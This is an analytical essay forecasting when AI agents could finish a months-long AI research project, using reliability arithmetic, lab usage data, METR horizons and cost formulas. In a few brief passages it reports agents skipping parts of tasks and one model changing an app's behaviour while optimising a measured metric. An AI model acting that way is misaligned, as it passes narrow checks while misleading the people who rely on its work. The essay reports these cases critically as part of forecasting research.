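The example project divides into about 19 pieces of 80 hours each. If an agent gets each piece right 80% of the time and nobody checks its work, the chance that all 19 are right is 1%. To have a 50% chance of finishing the project, it would have to get each piece right 96% of the time, and to have an 80% chance, almost 99%. So even moderate reliability on the whole project requires high reliability on each piece, and high reliability is the hardest to forecast. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because pieces of the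 same project are similar, so an agent that gets the first ones right is more likely to get the rest right.

Checking reduces the reliability each piece needs. Suppose the agent redoes a piece whenever a check finds a fault, and each new attempt also has an 80% chance of being right.

| Faulty pieces that the check catches | Chance that all 19 pieces are right |
|---|---|
| none | 1% |
| half | 11% |
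| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 95% |

With a check that catches 90% of faults, the agent makes only about 22% more attempts than without one. The benefit depends almost entirely on the quality of the check. Catching nearly all faults may be realistic for code with good tests, but even catching half may be difficult when the task is to choose an experiment or interpret a result. An agent that checks its own work may also overlook the same problem twice.

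Retrying a task does not always give an agent an independent chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that an agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The expected figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and task length alone determined the chance of success. According to Cotra's essay, Claude Opus 4.6 reliably completed four of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and completed another ten at least some of the time. It never completed the other five, and more attempts would probably not have helped.

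A few such pieces are enough to stop a whole project. If one piece in ten is beyond the agent, there is only a 14% chance that it can do all 19, even with perfect checks and unlimited attempts. Someone would then have to use a different model, give the piece to a person, or find a plan that avoids it. Changing the plan is often possible in research, but it takes the kind of judgement that dividing the project into pieces was supposed to make unnecessary.

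Restarting works best when an agent has become stuck or confused by its own earlier output. It can go back to the last saved version that passed its checks and continue from there. This doesn't help if the fault is older than that version. A check on a single piece can confirm that the training code does what the plan says, but not that the plan still makes sense. If the agent misses the evaluation bug in week five and saves its work every week, by week ten it has five saved versions that contain the error. It can return to the week-four version only if it traces the error to week five.

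## How much real research work do agents finish inside AI laboratories?

METR picks tasks that a computer can score, whereas researchers at AI companies give their agents whatever work they need done. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published figures on how well their agents do this work. The results look much worse than those on METR's benchmark. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, although the company's GPT-6 Astra model has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

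### OpenAI's record of its researchers' tasks

OpenAI sampled the everyday use of coding agents in its research organisation, where it calls everyone a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A classifier, itself an AI agent, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimates of how long they would take a person, but nobody did the tasks by hand to check these estimates. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

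According to OpenAI's report of 6 September, agents' success rates generally rose from January to July, but people often had to step in. In the last six months of that period, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

The second report, of 18 November, gives success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
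|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The example project is about 265 times as long as a typical task in the second row.

If OpenAI again left out the uncertain outcomes, the true rates could be different. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks in the first row had an uncertain outcome. A success rate of 46% among the other 70 means 32 successes, so the rate for all 100 could be from 32% to 62%. The lower end is more likely, because outcomes tend to be uncertain when the work calls for judgement, and agents are worse at such work.

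Other signs of the agents' usefulness don't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people.

### Which kinds of work succeed

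The average hides large differences between kinds of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Unaided success | Where it occurs in the example project |
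|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Watching the runs for faults |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Finding out why a run crashed |
| Communication | 69% | Writing the paper |
| Analysis | 58% | Comparing the recipe across model sizes |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Writing the training code |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Starting each run with the right settings |
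| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | Making the tests for the trained models |
| Code that serves models | 25% | Little of this needed |

A project needs nearly all of these. If it had only one task each in infrastructure, launching, monitoring, analysis and communication, and successes were independent, an agent would complete all five without help about 5% of the time. The example project contains dozens of such tasks.

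The table has no row for deciding what to study or designing the experiments. OpenAI's September report sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six categories of research work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. OpenAI's success rates therefore mostly measure how well agents carry out research that a person has already planned.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that, in interviews, OpenAI researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but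 only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

A suggestion that rescues a failing idea is a real contribution to research, but in this case a person recognised that the suggestion was good. An agent running the example project would have to make that judgment itself.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

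Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how large a part its model Claude plays in the work, not how often Claude succeeds. It uses the Epoch AI scale from the first section, on which AI "collaborates" at level 3 and "leads" under human supervision at level 4.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5, which for Anthropic includes finding the problem and putting the solution into use.

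Anthropic built the index from its own work records, including Slack messages. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, including 378 at the most detailed tier. Claude then studied how staff did these tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

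Anthropic's own models did the rating. A Claude model might overrate Claude's contribution, but the records could mislead any rater. They contain a lot of text by agents and little of what researchers said to each other before writing their requests. If one of those conversations settled which experiment to run, the records would make Claude's part look larger than it was. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its key metrics, which would help if they could also interview the staff.

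Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it would leave Claude some way from completing the example project on its own. Claude can lead a kind of work and still fail at it often, and the index does not count the failures. A person would still supervise every task in a project where Claude led them all. The share at level 5 is more relevant, and it was zero in August.

### How far real work lags behind the benchmark

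In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's records that the well-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He estimates that the length of real task at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's with its model Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period. The task lengths inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

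Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This correction may explain part of the difference between the two companies' figures.

His comparison uses an 80% success rate, but OpenAI's two published success rates for each month also allow a rough comparison at 50%. The next table compares OpenAI's rates with benchmark success rates calculated for METR's tasks, using the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 from earlier sections. It uses Claude Opus 4.6 as the best public model for March and Astra for October. The two workplace horizons are calculated from a logistic curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

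| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on METR's tasks | 12 hours | 40 hours |
| Success at 2 to 4 hours, METR's tasks | 78% | 91% |
| Success at 2 to 4 hours, OpenAI's work | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4 to 8 hours, METR's tasks | 66% | 84% |
| Success at 4 to 8 hours, OpenAI's work | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon on OpenAI's work | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's work | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

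At 50% success, the benchmark horizon in October was about 18 times as long as the workplace horizon, which supports the first half of Naam's argument. An agent that can complete half of METR's tasks that are a work-week long can complete half of OpenAI's research tasks only when they are about two hours long.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's workplace horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI's models still kept improving on benchmarks. According to TechRadar, their score on OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule of thumb of five points per doubling, their 80% horizon should double every 3.7 months.

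The calculated horizons show the same pattern at 80%, rising only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. But this is weak evidence, because OpenAI rounds its percentages to whole numbers. With the rounding alone, the actual change could be anything from a slight fall to more than a doubling.

At 50%, by contrast, the workplace horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October, doubling every five months (or every four to six, allowing for rounding). The benchmark horizon grew faster, 3.3-fold in about the same time, so the gap between them widened from 14-fold to 18-fold.

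For tasks of a fixed length, it is not clear that progress on real work has lagged behind METR's curve. The odds of completing a four-to-eight-hour task at OpenAI rose 3.6-fold from March to October. That is between the 2.8-fold rise that METR's curve gives for a move from a 12-hour to a 40-hour horizon and the 5.2-fold rise it gives when the starting point is GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December with a horizon of about six hours.

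The 80% horizon probably grows slowly because it depends on short tasks, which even good agents can fail for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose one request in ten is so unclear, or its tools so broken, that nobody could complete it. Leaving those requests out would raise October's 50% horizon by about a third, from 2.2 to 3 hours, but the 80% horizon by more than half, from 16 to 26 minutes. If it were one request in five, no agent could reach 80%. Naam's correction is meant to deal with this, but it depends on a good estimate of how many such requests there are, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to that number.

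This is stronger evidence against a growing gap than against a large one. It also counts against Witkin's argument, in *Against the METR graph*, that we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. If Witkin were right, it would be a strange coincidence that success on OpenAI's real tasks rose at roughly the pace the benchmark implied.

### Why the two measures differ

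One reason for the large gap is that the hours measure different things. METR times skilled people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their code, each hour represents more work. Multiplying 2.2 hours by the factor of five to 18 from METR's experiment with its own software gives 11 to 40 hours, and the top of that range would close the gap at 50% success.

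Naam accepts that this could explain a factor of up to ten, but says that isn't enough to account for a factor of 33 or 41. That is right at 80% success, where a factor of three or four remains, but it is much less clear at 50%.

METR's tasks also differ from real work. Witkin quotes METR as saying that few of its tasks penalize mistakes or require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently. Launching a training run involves both, because a wrong setting can waste days of time on expensive chips before anyone notices. OpenAI's agents succeeded at this without help only 35% of the time.

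The mix of tasks at OpenAI also changes from month to month. As agents improve, staff tend to give them more ambitious work, which can hide progress even among tasks of similar length. OpenAI reported that agents completed 13% of tasks of four to eight hours in March and 35% in October. Suppose that in March, 80% of these tasks were routine, and agents completed 15% of the routine ones and 5% of the hard ones. Suppose that in October, only 40% were routine, and agents completed 60% of the routine ones and 18% of the hard ones. These hypothetical figures match the reported averages, but with March's mix of tasks, the October average would have been 52%.

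But changes in the mix of tasks could equally have made the agents' progress look larger than it was. OpenAI warns that some of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae notes. According to the September report, technical help and monitoring, which have the highest success rates, grew especially strongly as a share of agents' work between January and August. Moving ten percentage points of tasks from serving code to monitoring raises the average success rate by more than five points, even if the agents don't improve. The two effects pull in opposite directions, and the published averages don't show which is larger.

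The records also define success differently. METR's scoring programs check a finished result. OpenAI's classifier infers from traces of ordinary work whether researchers got what they wanted, and it may accept work that later turns out to be wrong. TechRadar reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. On the other hand, an impatient researcher at OpenAI can interrupt an agent that might have succeeded unaided, while agents on METR's tasks are not interrupted and have time to find their own mistakes.

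METR tests one model at a time, while OpenAI's averages cover whichever models its staff used in a given month. From 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. This restriction may have kept some everyday work on weaker models in the middle of the period for which Naam finds slow growth. Naam also mentions that OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so joining the September and November figures into one series would be a mistake.

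### What a fair comparison would need

A company could remove most of these differences by testing every new model on the same sample of its own tasks. It could draw, say, 300 tasks at random from those its researchers worked on in March, including ones they never gave to an agent, and save the code and data as they were at the time. Each model would attempt all 300 with the same harness and budget, and without human help. Researchers who didn't know which model had done the work would judge the results by the same standard each time.

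To compare the results with METR's, the company would also have to time both its own researchers and skilled newcomers on some of the tasks. This would show how much of the 18-fold gap is due to the difference in hours. The company would have to exclude models whose training data included the solutions, which gets harder every month because companies may train on their own code.

METR's experiment with its own software was a small version of this, but it included far too few tasks to show a trend. Until someone does it on a larger scale, the internal records are better evidence of what agents now do for researchers than of how quickly the agents are improving.

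### How much later would the example project come?

If real work is the right measure, the trend should start from 2.2 hours in October 2026 instead of 40 hours in September. The example project is then 9.4 doublings away instead of 5.2. Each date below is a calculation that assumes a constant doubling time.

| Starting point | Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | 3.6 months | March 2028 | December 2028 |
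| OpenAI's work | 3.6 months | August 2029 | July 2030 |
| OpenAI's work | 5 months | September 2030 | December 2031 |
| OpenAI's work | 7 months | April 2032 | January 2034 |

Changing only the starting point delays the 50% date by 17 months. If horizons on real work also keep doubling at their own rate of once every five months, the delay is two and a half years. By then, slower growth in compute could push the date back further. The 80% dates from OpenAI's work are the least reliable because they start from the 16-minute figure, which small errors can change a lot.

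Even the date in the second row may be too late, because it is based on a gap as large for a three-month project as for an afternoon's work. If the gap exists mainly because METR's people have to learn unfamiliar code, it should shrink as tasks get longer. If a factor of three remained, the 50% date would be September 2028, the same as calculated earlier for newcomers. If the gap comes from unclear goals and damaging mistakes, it will not shrink as tasks get longer, and August 2029 or later is more realistic. Success rates on tasks lasting several weeks would help distinguish between these explanations.

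## Have agents already completed work that would take people months?

Agents have already done software work that would have taken people months, according to those who ran them. In every such case, someone could test the result quickly and easily, usually by running the code. There is no equally clear success in open research. Agents handle the engineering in research much better than the decisions, and the example project needs both.

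### Large software projects

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner reported that agents had ported Bun, his toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language in 11 days. One engineer supervised the port of 535,496 lines of code. People would have to port about 360 lines an hour to match this in the example project's 1,500 hours, so the port was probably the larger job. If the engineer supervised full-time, that took about 90 hours, which is a small share of the labour but far more attention than reading one report a week.

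A port suits agents because the old program shows what the new one should do, and a computer can compare the two versions on thousands of inputs. The same is true of other software that copies something that already exists. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes *MirrorCode*, a test in which agents recreate existing programs. Claude Opus 4.6 recreated a toolkit of 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI believed would take a person weeks.

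Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that an early tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, and that the job would have taken a team of engineers weeks. If that means five people working for four weeks, it comes to 800 person-hours, or 850 lines per person-hour. Nobody rewrites code by hand that fast, so most of the changes must have been repetitive. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of how much work an agent has done.

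Anthropic also had its models port HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic between servers, from the C programming language to Rust. Opus 5.5 finished in 9.5 hours and the older Fable 5.1 in 12, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). The article gives no estimate of how long the port would take people.

The most detailed account is by Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. In early 2026 he gave agents two software projects that he thought would each take three to 30 person-years. He chose the goals, wrote the harness, and spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, how to measure it, and which infrastructure to use. He reused much of this guidance for other tasks.

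By Greenblatt's own estimate, the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. In one, their program matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, they were on course to produce a program that was impressive but mostly worse than the best free one of its kind. The code quality was low in both, though he later found ways to improve it.

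Three to 12 work-months is between a third and four thirds of the labour in the example project. But the agents didn't finish either project. Even if they did 12 months of work on a project that needed only three person-years, they completed a third of it.

Greenblatt also had to remind the agents which measurements mattered most, tell them to keep going, and ask them to clean up their code, although his instructions already covered this. He expects large gains if a person gives the agents 15 minutes of advice every day or so, because many of their mistakes are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project. Over three months, this advice would take about 23 hours, or 1.5% of the example project's labour. But the agents would still depend on a person to notice when they had lost sight of the goal.

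All of these estimates of human time are guesses by people who looked at the finished work. Nobody timed a human team on the same tasks. Greenblatt keeps the exact tasks secret, so nobody else can check his range. Companies also tend to publicise their best results. The cases are good evidence that agents can sometimes do this much work, but they don't show how often.

### Why a quick test makes such a difference

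An agent that can test its work quickly can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test reveals it. To guard against faulty tests, Greenblatt suggests having several agents write them separately, or having the agent improve them as it works.

In the recovery model described earlier, an agent that recovers from mistakes faster than it makes them has no finite 50% horizon. Greenblatt thinks agents are already approaching this point on easy-to-check software that needs no new ideas, because mistakes in such software are unusually easy to notice. He estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, their 50% horizon on such software was between one month and several years, assuming they could spend about as much on computing as it would cost to have people do the work. He thought their 90%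 horizon was much shorter.

His range is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he considers a factor of over 100 plausible. He had expected a factor of four. If the factor of 20 also applied to GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon, its horizon on such software would be 800 hours. Horizons would then reach 1,500 hours in less than one doubling, around the end of 2026. With a factor of 38 or more, Astra's horizon would already be at least 1,500 hours. These calculations are rough, partly because METR has since added more open-ended tasks to its suite.

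Greenblatt also guessed that agents' horizon on AI companies' internal tasks was only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's later figures imply that it was 14 to 18 times shorter, though part of that gap may come from counting human hours differently. Together, these numbers imply that the best agents have a 50% horizon of about two hours on OpenAI's everyday work and several hundred hours on easy-to-check software, a difference that a single time horizon would not show.

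Quick tests may not fully explain why agents succeed at very long tasks. A reader of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* on the forum LessWrong argues that agents succeed mainly because these tasks are easy to split up and hand out. On this view, agents can probably do a project if a giant team of people who each know little about it could, but they should do much worse on tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide.

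One of Greenblatt's own experiments fits this prediction. He asked agents to improve on something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily. The result was easy to check, but the agents made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They could run a quick test to see whether an idea had failed, but they were bad at finding good ideas and at deciding which ones deserved more time. They mostly adjusted details, and they wasted time waiting for runs to finish.

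This is one experiment, and people would also find the task hard. Still, the difference between about a week and 3 to 12 months is large, given that the harness was the same and the models were of a similar generation. It suggests that a quick test is not enough when progress depends on new ideas.

Tests also measure only what someone thought to include. When Anthropic asked its models to make every page of a web app load faster, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. The older Opus 5 made smaller improvements and also changed how the app behaved. A test that measured only loading time would have shown the improvements but not the changes in behavior.

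### How much of the example project is easy to check?

Greenblatt thinks that only a limited part of AI research is like this. Writing a faster version of an experiment usually qualifies, if the researcher has specified the experiment exactly and a slow but correct version exists for comparison. So do building well-specified internal tools and running experiments in which a cheap benchmark can measure how different instructions affect a model.

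Optimising a full-size training run doesn't, because checking whether a change is correct and efficient takes expensive experiments. He is unsure about collecting data and building training environments, since it isn't easy to tell whether an environment is any good.

In the example project, the training code could be easy to check on small models, but the choice of model sizes and a fair baseline, and the interpretation of the results, would be hard to check. Suppose half of the 1,500 hours went to work with quick tests, and agents could do all of it today. Astra's 40 hours would still have to double 4.2 times to reach the other 750. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach 50% success on that remaining work in December 2027, only 3.6 months sooner than on the whole project.

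Even that assumes agents do as well on the remaining half as on METR's tasks. If that half is mostly decisions that no test can settle, agents will probably do worse.

### Attempts at open research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a test closer to the example project. Agents worked on unpublished research questions, so the answers were not on the internet, and did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the two resulting papers and rejected both.

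Human researchers supplied the questions, which made the test slightly easier than one that included choosing a topic. Experts in the field decided whether to accept the result, which is close to the standard of success in the first section. But they may have preferred their own approach to the question, and two papers are a very small sample. If agents succeeded on half of all such projects, two independent attempts would both fail a quarter of the time, so the study doesn't rule out a 50% success rate. It does show that an agent can complete the engineering and still fail at the research.

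Greenblatt had a similar experience when he tried to automate small projects in AI safety research. At first, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of the task. Better instructions and a better harness mostly fixed that. The biggest remaining obstacle was poor judgement, as the agents made somewhat bad choices or thought something was good when it wasn't.

His setup nevertheless completed pieces of fairly straightforward projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He expected it to soon handle many weeks of well-specified safety research. The example project would take nine work-months and is less well specified, so it is beyond this level, but by less than OpenAI's success rates on everyday tasks suggest.

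Research results in mathematics can be easy to check. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include formal proofs, which are written in such detail that a computer can verify every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A mathematician has to check those, which may take days for each manuscript.

A formal proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that anyone needed the theorem or that its formal statement matches the question the mathematician had in mind. Most experiments in AI research can't be checked even to this extent, because no program can confirm that a comparison between two training recipes was fair.

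### METR's tests of research judgement

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on research judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI abilities, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

Designing a test of AI resembles the planning stage of the example project, because the designer has to decide what to measure, foresee how a result could mislead, and keep the cost reasonable. Scoring arguments is more like the final stage, when a researcher decides whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

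METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring arguments. But the same article says newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

These findings are compatible if a design can meet the bar without being useful. Suppose staff scored each design out of ten, with the bar at five, and would use only designs that scored at least eight. If a model's designs all scored between five and six, the model would be borderline above the bar, but none of its designs would be useful. In practice, a competent design might not be useful because it repeats what METR already measures or costs more than it is worth.

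If models' judgement went from clearly inadequate to borderline in one year, that improvement matters as much as the current level. But no one can convert it into hours or a doubling time, because a rating of "borderline" doesn't correspond to a task length. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. He thinks understanding such tasks will take much more work. METR's test of design is limited partly because its own staff decided what was useful. Other researchers might have used some of the designs, or disliked even the better ones.

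METR (2026) had looked for similar weaknesses before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had access to the model for ten working days and tested it on five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests how well a model reasons about arguments that people can't settle by calculation.

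METR found that Claude Opus 5.5 was moderately better than Fable 5.1 but not a sudden jump, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*. On long tasks, METR saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid, and it considered the model unlikely to be able to automate AI research completely. An agent could complete the example project well before agents can do that.

Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR calls the evaluation preliminary. Ten working days would also be too short to follow an agent through a project that took it several weeks.

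According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers also find in daily use that their agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Everyday use, Greenblatt's projects and METR's tests have different weaknesses as evidence, so their agreement makes it unlikely that poor judgement is an artefact of one test.

### Why judgement may improve more slowly

Judgement is hard to train by reinforcement learning, because no program can score it. If a model needs 10,000 scored attempts to improve, an expert who spends an hour scoring each one would need five years of full-time work. The expert might not be able to score a choice of research direction until the research is finished months later. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in AI capabilities may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

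Greenblatt adds that a quick test lets the company train the model and lets the finished agent keep improving its own work. He sees a large drop in performance when the company can check a task during training but the agent can't check it while working, and a further, much smaller drop when even the company can't check the task easily. If he is right, giving models more problems with hidden answers will help much less than giving agents better ways to test their own work.

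He suspects that judgement comes mostly from pre-training, or from reinforcement learning in the same field. Judgement doesn't seem to transfer well between fields. He estimates that pre-training improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

If time horizons grow only as fast as judgement improves, and so double every 7.2 to 10.8 months instead of every 3.6, agents with a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would reach 50% success on the example project between October 2029 and May 2031. This is only an illustration, because slower progress in pre-training may not slow the growth of time horizons by the same factor, and 40 hours is probably too high a starting point for work that depends on judgement. Greenblatt thought that pre-training might improve unusually fast in 2026, which would shorten the delay.

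### Can trial and error replace judgement?

Human researchers need judgement partly because they have time to try only a few ideas. An agent that can try hundreds may find a good one even if it chooses badly. Greenblatt often made up for his agents' poor judgement by having them do a project much more thoroughly, though this also produced a lot of low-value work. He also believes that much progress in AI comes from fairly uninteresting research, which fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up a great deal.

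Agents already help people run trials faster. OpenAI researchers can test some experimental tools in one day instead of several, according to TechRadar. The researchers still decide what to try and whether it worked.

How far thoroughness can replace judgement depends on how long a trial takes. Suppose that one in four of an expert's ideas works but only one in 20 of an agent's. The expert needs eight trials to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that works, and the agent needs 45. The table shows how long those trials would take.

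| Kind of trial | Expert, 8 trials | Agent, 45 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute test on a computer | 80 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Two-day training run | 16 days | 3 months |
| Two-week laboratory experiment, one at a time | 16 weeks | 90 weeks |
| Two-week laboratory experiment, ten at a time | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |

An agent with poor judgement loses less than a day if each test takes ten minutes. If each test were a two-day training run, finding one good idea would take all three months of the example project. Running several at once would shorten the search but would not reduce the computing power needed.

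For this reason, Greenblatt considers the need for cheap tests a major limit on automated research. To get more from expensive experiments than the best human experts do, an agent would need judgement at least as good as theirs. At the rate of progress he saw in spring 2026, that was at least several years away. The example project doesn't require judgement that good, because its standard is the work of an ordinary competent team.

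Trial and error has another weakness when results are noisy, which is that an agent that tries many bad ideas will collect many false successes. Suppose that each idea that doesn't work still has a 5% chance of looking as if it does. The agent's 45 trials would then produce, on average, about two real successes and two false ones, while the expert's eight would produce two real successes and only 0.3 false ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that this happened in METR's study of the NanoGPT competition, where the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random noise.

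Repeating every apparent success once would remove nearly all the false ones, and on a computer this usually takes few resources. Repetition doesn't help with systematic errors, such as the faulty evaluation code in week five of the example project, because the same fault produces the same result again. Catching that kind of error requires the judgement to suspect the code.

### What carries over to laboratory science

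Laboratory projects include plenty of computer work that agents can already do, such as writing the analysis code. But repeatedly trying something, testing it and fixing it works much less well for laboratory experiments, because each test may take days or weeks.

Suppose a team of three spends 13 weeks studying how a drug affects cells. Each round of the experiment takes two weeks because the cells have to grow, so six rounds take 12 of the 13 weeks. An agent that planned every round and analysed every result instantly would save at most one week. It could finish much sooner only if it needed fewer rounds, which would require choosing better experiments than the team did.

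The successes with large software projects are therefore least informative about fields with slow experiments. In those fields, an agent can't make up for bad choices by working through the night, and it needs people or robots to do the physical work. Poor judgement also does more harm, since every badly chosen experiment uses up materials and bench space.

Some laboratory work allows trial and error on a large scale. If a robot can test 1,000 compounds at once and a machine can measure the results, even an agent that guesses poorly may need only one round to find a compound that works. Agents should make the fastest progress in such laboratories, provided the measurement reflects what the researchers care about. A compound that kills cancer cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient, and finding that out takes years.

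## Would an AI project cost less than scarce human researchers?

An agent that succeeds on half of all projects like the example meets only part of the standard from the first section. It must also cost no more than the human team would, counting failed attempts and the work of identifying them.

Let A be the cost of one attempt, V the cost of checking the result, and p the chance of success. If the checkers catch every failure and each retry has an independent chance, a company needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of one success is

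(A + V) / p

At $150 an hour, the three people in the example cost $225,000 for their 1,500 hours. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and a researcher needs 200 hours to check each result, which costs $30,000. The agent is then cheaper than the team if an attempt costs less than $82,500. At $500 an hour, the team costs $750,000 and each check $100,000, so the limit rises to $275,000. (Over 2,000 working hours, these rates come to $300,000 and $1 million a year. METR (2026) considers the first a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher.)

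An attempt has a 50% chance of saving 1,500 hours of a researcher's time, or 750 on average. Checking it takes 200 hours, which leaves an average saving of 550. Both limits equal the cost of those 550 hours, so at any rate of pay, an attempt is worth buying if it costs less than a researcher is paid for 550 hours.

The same limit applies if retries aren't independent. Suppose the company lets the agent try once and gives the project to people if it fails. It spends A + V for a chance p of saving the whole cost of the team, so the attempt pays off if A + V is less than p times that cost. Agents' repeated runs on METR's tasks mostly had the same outcome, so a company would be unwise to keep retrying a project that the agent has already failed twice.

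The limit depends heavily on the success rate:

| Chance of success | Most an attempt can cost, at $150 an hour | Most an attempt can cost, at $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | agent loses even if it is free | agent loses even if it is free |
| 20% | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% | $82,500 | $275,000 |
| 80% | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Below a success rate of about 13%, checking takes more hours than the agent saves. Agents may be closer to the low-success end of the table than their benchmark scores suggest. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its publications, reports a November 2026 test of six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None met its standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

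The 200 hours of checking are an assumption, since nobody has measured how long it takes to check a three-month project done by an agent. If it took 750 hours, an agent with a 50% success rate could not cost less than human researchers, even if it were free to run. Hurried checking would not solve this, because it could miss failures. If the checkers caught only 80% of failures, ten attempts would produce, on average, five correct results and one wrong result that passed the check, so one accepted result in six would be wrong.

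On the other hand, the formula understates the human team's cost by assuming that the team always succeeds and that nobody has to check its work. If people succeeded 80% of the time and their results also needed 200 hours of checking, each success would cost about $319,000 at the lower rate. Running the agent could then cost up to $129,000 per attempt.

### Failed attempts also use up experiments

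Both sides need computing power for their experiments, which in AI research can cost more than the people. If the experiments cost E, the human team pays for them once, while the agent pays for them in every attempt. With C as the cost of the team's labour, an attempt is worth buying if

A < pC − V − (1 − p)E

At a 50% success rate, every $100,000 of experiments lowers the limit on A by $50,000. At $150 an hour, the limit reaches zero with $165,000 of experiments, so even an agent that costs nothing to run would only break even. At $500 an hour, the limit reaches zero with $550,000 of experiments. A study that trains language models of several sizes could cost this much or far more.

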